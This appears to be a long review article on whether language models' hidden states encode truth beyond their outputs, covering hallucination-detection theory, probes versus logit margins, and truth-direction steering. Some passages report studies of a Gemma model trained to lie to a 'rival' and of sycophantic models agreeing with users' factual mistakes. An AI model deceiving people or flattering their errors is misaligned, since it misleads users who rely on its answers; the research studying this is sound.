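Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a detector whose only examples are true statements. The detector has a list of possible sets of truths but doesn't know which is the real one. It sees true statements one at a time and can check whether a language model produces any given statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the model ever produces a falsehood. They prove that a detector can succeed exactly when the true examples would eventually allow a learner to identify the real set of truths.

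A detector can succeed in the case that Karbasi and colleagues use to illustrate their claim that none can. The statements are numbers, and the true ones are the multiples of some unknown number. The detector can take the largest number that divides all the examples so far. If the truths are the even numbers, 2 will eventually appear among the examples, and from then on the answer will be 2. The detector can then check the model against the correct set.

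A different example does show the problem. Suppose that either all whole numbers are true or only those from 1 up to some limit are, and that the model produces every whole number.

1. The detector sees the number 1 again and again. Perhaps 1 is the only truth, so the detector must eventually report that the model hallucinates.
2. The number 2 then appears. Perhaps the limit is 2, so the detector must at some point report a hallucination again.
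3. The same happens with 3, 4 and every later number. In that case all numbers are true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector keeps reporting that it does.

Labelled falsehoods solve this problem. If the limit is 10, the detector will eventually receive 11 with the label "false", detect that the model produces it, and report a hallucination from then on. If all numbers are true, it will never receive such a label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that the same method works for every list of possible truths in their framework.

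The impossibility result concerns a detector that has no access to hidden states and must work for every possibility on its list, so it doesn't prove that every probe trained without labelled falsehoods must fail. Contrast-consistent search uses hidden states, but without labels it could still find the wrong feature, as it did with "Banana" and "Shed".

The positive result is weaker than it sounds because the detector works only after someone has labelled one of the model's actual errors. A useful probe must recognise unlabelled errors, which is possible only if they share something with the labelled ones. Cheang and colleagues gave their probes 1,000 labelled associated errors, and the best still reached only 0.69. If a model learned a falsehood from the same kinds of text as its facts, and stored nothing that conflicts with it, a probe might be unable to detect the falsehood even with a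 perfectly labelled training set.

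## Whether hidden states hold more about truth than the answer shows

Even when a probe separates true answers from false ones, the model's output may already contain the same information. For instance, if a model gives its right answers high probabilities and its wrong ones low probabilities, anyone who can see those probabilities can spot the errors without a probe. To support the popular claim that language models know more than they say, a probe has to do better than the best available method that uses only the output.

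### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the claim precise by treating knowledge as the ability to rank answers. Take a question with some right answers and some plausible wrong ones, and a method that gives each answer a score. Then

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer),

which is much like an AUROC for a single question. A score is external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a clear margin.

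The researchers asked three models about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the answer's probability, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score, in relative terms (0.7 rather than 0.5, for example). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 48% for Mistral 7B, but only 14% for Llama 3 8B and 12.5% in a smaller test of Qwen3-32B.

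One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the probability of "True" five, and the probe all eight. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it.

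A perfect K is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. In the Volvo example, a rule that preferred answers sharing a word with the question would also rank all eight pairs correctly. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and answers in the training data separate from those in the test, so the probe couldn't memorise the facts, but it could still have learned such a rule. The rule should help less with authors and record labels, where the gap also appeared. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer.

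The comparison also favoured the probe because it was trained on labelled answers, while the three external scores had no training. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) has the same imbalance. It reports that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen labelled examples often estimates economic statistics better than the language model's written answer. A fairer test would also use labelled examples to get better estimates from the output.

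### A model that always answered YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a candidate conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

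A linear probe, tested on logical structures that it hadn't seen in training, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. This looks like a striking case of hidden knowledge. But the researchers also examined the logit margin,

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO).

If the model has to choose between these two words, it answers YES whenever m is above zero. The margin was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the answer would always be YES, but the margin tended to be larger for valid conclusions. Without any training, it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information about validity had therefore reached the output but was lost when the fixed threshold at zero turned every margin into the same answer.

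Six invented margins show how this can happen.

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Margin minus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | 3.5 | 1 |
| 5 | no | 2 | −0.5 |
| 6 | no | 1 | −1.5 |

All six margins are positive, so the model answers YES every time and gets three right. Yet in eight of the nine pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the larger margin, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Subtracting 2.5 from every margin leaves the order unchanged, but the model would then answer five of the six correctly.

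Some of the probe's success did not depend on logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, so many of the invalid conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves. A better test used conclusions with the same words but with the roles swapped. For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model evidently compared the conclusion with the premises.

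### Moving the threshold

The mean margin in Qwen3-0.6B was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues used 29 of the 30 logical structures to fit a number to subtract from every margin, then tested it on the remaining structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Subtracting the median margin worked equally well, and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so subtracting one number closed about 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's answers and the probe.

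Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. They moved the mean margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the margin's AUROC changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No shift of the original threshold could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added information.

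Larger models had less need of the repair.

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy after shifting the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on free answers because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin directly avoided that problem. The small model's bias towards YES doesn't seem to come from training it to please users, because the version without chat training had it too.

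Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the question, the order of the options and the answer words in five models. Across 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the mean margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A different failure appeared when the model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one arrangement, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the answers reversed, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

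The threshold account can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, though, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores wouldn't change their order. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, but their evidence comes from synthetic yes-or-no tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

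### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers don't distinguish true from false, Villuri and colleagues compare the margin with a probe to tell three cases apart:

- Miscalibrated: the margin separates true from false, but the threshold is in the wrong place. Moving the threshold repairs the answers.
- Concealed: a probe separates true from false, but the margin doesn't. Any repair requires access to the hidden states.
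- Absent: neither separates them, so there is nothing for a linear probe to recover.

An answer can conceal information without any intention to hide it, because the margin depends on just one direction in the last hidden state and the information may lie along another. In the earlier example with units A and B, A − B separated the true statements from the false ones. If the output instead depended on A + B, it would be 7 for both statements about Paris and 3 for both about penguins, so it would distinguish the topics but not true statements from false ones.

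Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic questions, but there was also some concealment, since the probe still did better than the margin. To check that a probe wouldn't find a signal everywhere, the researchers created a maze task. Each prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. Each false position was the correct one for some other path, so a probe that saw only the position did no better than chance, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

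The 0.6B model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither held much information about the correct answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap is larger than the one on the logic questions, and the margin was barely better than guessing, so the results on shorter paths look more like concealment than miscalibration. How much a probe adds to the output may depend on how far the model gets with a problem.

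### Comparing probes with everything visible

The written answer can also show whether it is correct. When Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier using ten visible features, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes. With keyword-based labels, its AUROC on new structures was 0.870, compared with 0.856 for the probes. With labels from two stronger language models, it beat the probes on the 4B model by 12 to 13 points. The classifier did well because these small models often failed by writing fragments. A model that writes complete, fluent errors would leave fewer such clues.

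Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states added to a stronger baseline. The baseline combined the answer, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and statistics on token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. One task was to recall codes for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, where an error meant giving a code that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity. The table gives AUROCs for predicting errors.

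| Model and task | Hidden state alone | Output-side baseline | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, codes | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, codes | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The baseline in the table included only the text of the chosen option, but Llama often explained its choice too. Including the whole response reduced the gain for Llama from 0.060 to 0.039. Hidden states still added something in every case, but far less than their AUROCs alone would suggest.

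The gains on codes are tiny partly because the baseline had little room for improvement. The relative benefit of adding hidden states was similar on both tasks. On codes, it reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs by about 14% in both models. On multiple choice, with the whole response in the baseline, the reduction was 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama. The baseline for codes may also be unrealistically strong, because the same invented codes could appear in the training and test data. The code alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, and Li, Ma and Wang say they can't tell from their data how well the method would work on new codes.

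A weak baseline can make hidden states look more informative than they are. Armstrong and colleagues argued that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses, because selecting answers with a direction in the hidden states was right more often than selecting them by the model's probabilities. But they scored each answer by the probability of its wording, which can depend on how short or common the wording is. They also used fifty labelled examples to find the direction and none to adjust the probabilities. A better use of the output might therefore have done as well.

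Two other studies find that much of what probes detect is also available from other sources. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) tests whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than another model's hidden states for the same question, and finds no advantage on standard tests. It suggests that models so often get the same questions right and wrong that any knowledge private to one model is hard to detect.

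### Lying and agreeing with a mistaken user

Information can be visible in the output and still play no part in producing it, so these comparisons don't settle whether a model uses what a probe finds. A false answer may depend on the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a Gemma model trained to tell an ally whether a secret number is 0 or 1, and to give a rival the opposite answer. The model answered the rival falsely every time, and a probe trained on conversations with both recovered the number perfectly. Anyone who knew the rule could also recover it by reversing the model's answer to the rival. The model must use the number to lie this reliably, but it may not use the direction the probe found. The prompt also stated the number, so the probe may have detected only a stored copy.

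*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistake, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model may fail to detect the mistake, or it may detect it and agree anyway. Pandey measured how differently each attention head behaved when users stated right and wrong beliefs, and when the model was given isolated true and false statements about other facts. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 heads with the largest differences were the same for both tasks, where chance would give about one. Across 12 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the shared proportion of top heads ranged from 40% to 87%.

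Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. This is good evidence that the model uses these heads, because they affect whether it contradicts a user, and the stable accuracy is evidence against general damage. The model also doesn't need the heads to judge isolated statements, even though they respond to whether those statements are true. Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed the same too, but at 50%, which is weak evidence if half of the statements were true, because guessing would give the same score.

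The evidence that models detect the error and "agree anyway" is weaker. Pandey chose the heads by averaging over all prompts with a wrong belief, whether or not the model agreed with it. Gemma resisted the user in 72% of cases, and those cases alone could have produced the signal. Showing that the model detected the error and agreed anyway would require finding the signal in the other 28%. If the signal were weaker there, the model might have agreed because it hadn't clearly detected the mistake.

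The heads don't all have to represent truth along one direction. When users gave opinions on contested questions, many of the same heads responded, but along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for factual errors. So a head can contribute to several kinds of agreement and carry different information for each.

Later training can change how often a model agrees with mistaken users while leaving the shared heads largely unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with 39% of mistaken users, and its successor Llama-3.3-70B with 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction from the hidden states raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one, which suggests that the newer model depended more on the signal. A shift in the threshold for contradicting users might explain part of the change,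 but checking this would require the logit margins. Silencing the shared heads no longer had a reliable effect at 70 billion parameters, probably because other heads carried the same information.

### Pushing a model towards true answers

If a model has the right answer but doesn't give it, pushing its hidden states towards truth might help. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, were among the first to try this on written answers. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head in LLaMA-7B, using questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate. They then chose the 48 best heads and, for each token the model wrote, changed a head's output z to

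z + ασθ.

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and α sets the strength of the push. The experiment used α = 15, a push of 15 standard deviations, which is far outside the output's usual range.

The method is best known for its effect on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It doubled Alpaca's combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA, but other results were more modest.

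| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, written answers on TruthfulQA | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| Alpaca, multiple choice on TruthfulQA | 27.8% | 31.9% |
| LLaMA-7B, Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| LLaMA-7B, TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

The last three tests used directions learned from TruthfulQA and gave the model answers to choose from. On LLaMA-7B, using the difference of averages as the direction raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while a random direction raised it to 31.2%. The learned direction therefore has a causal effect that an arbitrary push doesn't. But if it mainly represented truth, one might expect a larger gain when Alpaca had to choose between true and false answers. The push may instead have made the model less likely to repeat popular myths, which would help a lot when it writes its own answers to TruthfulQA.

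A model can be perfectly truthful but uninformative by replying "I have no comment", and stronger pushes produced more such replies. In Vicuna, another LLaMA model, truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. This implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

Li, Patel and colleagues took a gap of 40 percentage points between their probe's accuracy and the model's as a sign of unexpressed knowledge. But the two figures measure different abilities. The probe only had to label a supplied answer true or false, and would get half right by guessing, while the model had to write a true answer. Recognising a wrong answer doesn't require having the right one, as Gekhman and colleagues also point out.

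Later tests of the method have been less encouraging. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) describes the method's gains on a Llama 2 chat model as modest. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) notes that the method pushes every answer equally hard, which can turn correct answers into wrong ones. That paper gets better results by intervening only when a probe detects a problem. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), a related method that pushed a Llama model to follow a supplied text raised its score by 0.17 on texts with updated facts but lowered it by 0.21 on texts with distractors. The direction used seems to have represented reliance on the text, whether or not the text was trustworthy.

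Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes to detect wrong trivia answers in seven models, then pushed each model along the corresponding direction at six strengths, but no wrong answer became right. This doesn't refute the original method, which changed many heads at every token, because they pushed only once, at one layer, just before the answer began. A rate of exactly zero is also surprising, since even random changes should occasionally correct an answer. The push may have been too weak or in the wrong place.

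A simpler reason why detecting errors may not help to correct them is that steering can correct an answer only if the right one is already available somewhere in the model. If a model hasn't stored the name of Brenda Johnston's father, its hidden states may show that any name it gives is a guess, but pushing them along a truth direction can't supply the right name. The small effects of steering along general and domain-specific truth directions fit this explanation, but they would also fit a model that has the right answer and doesn't use those directions to choose it.
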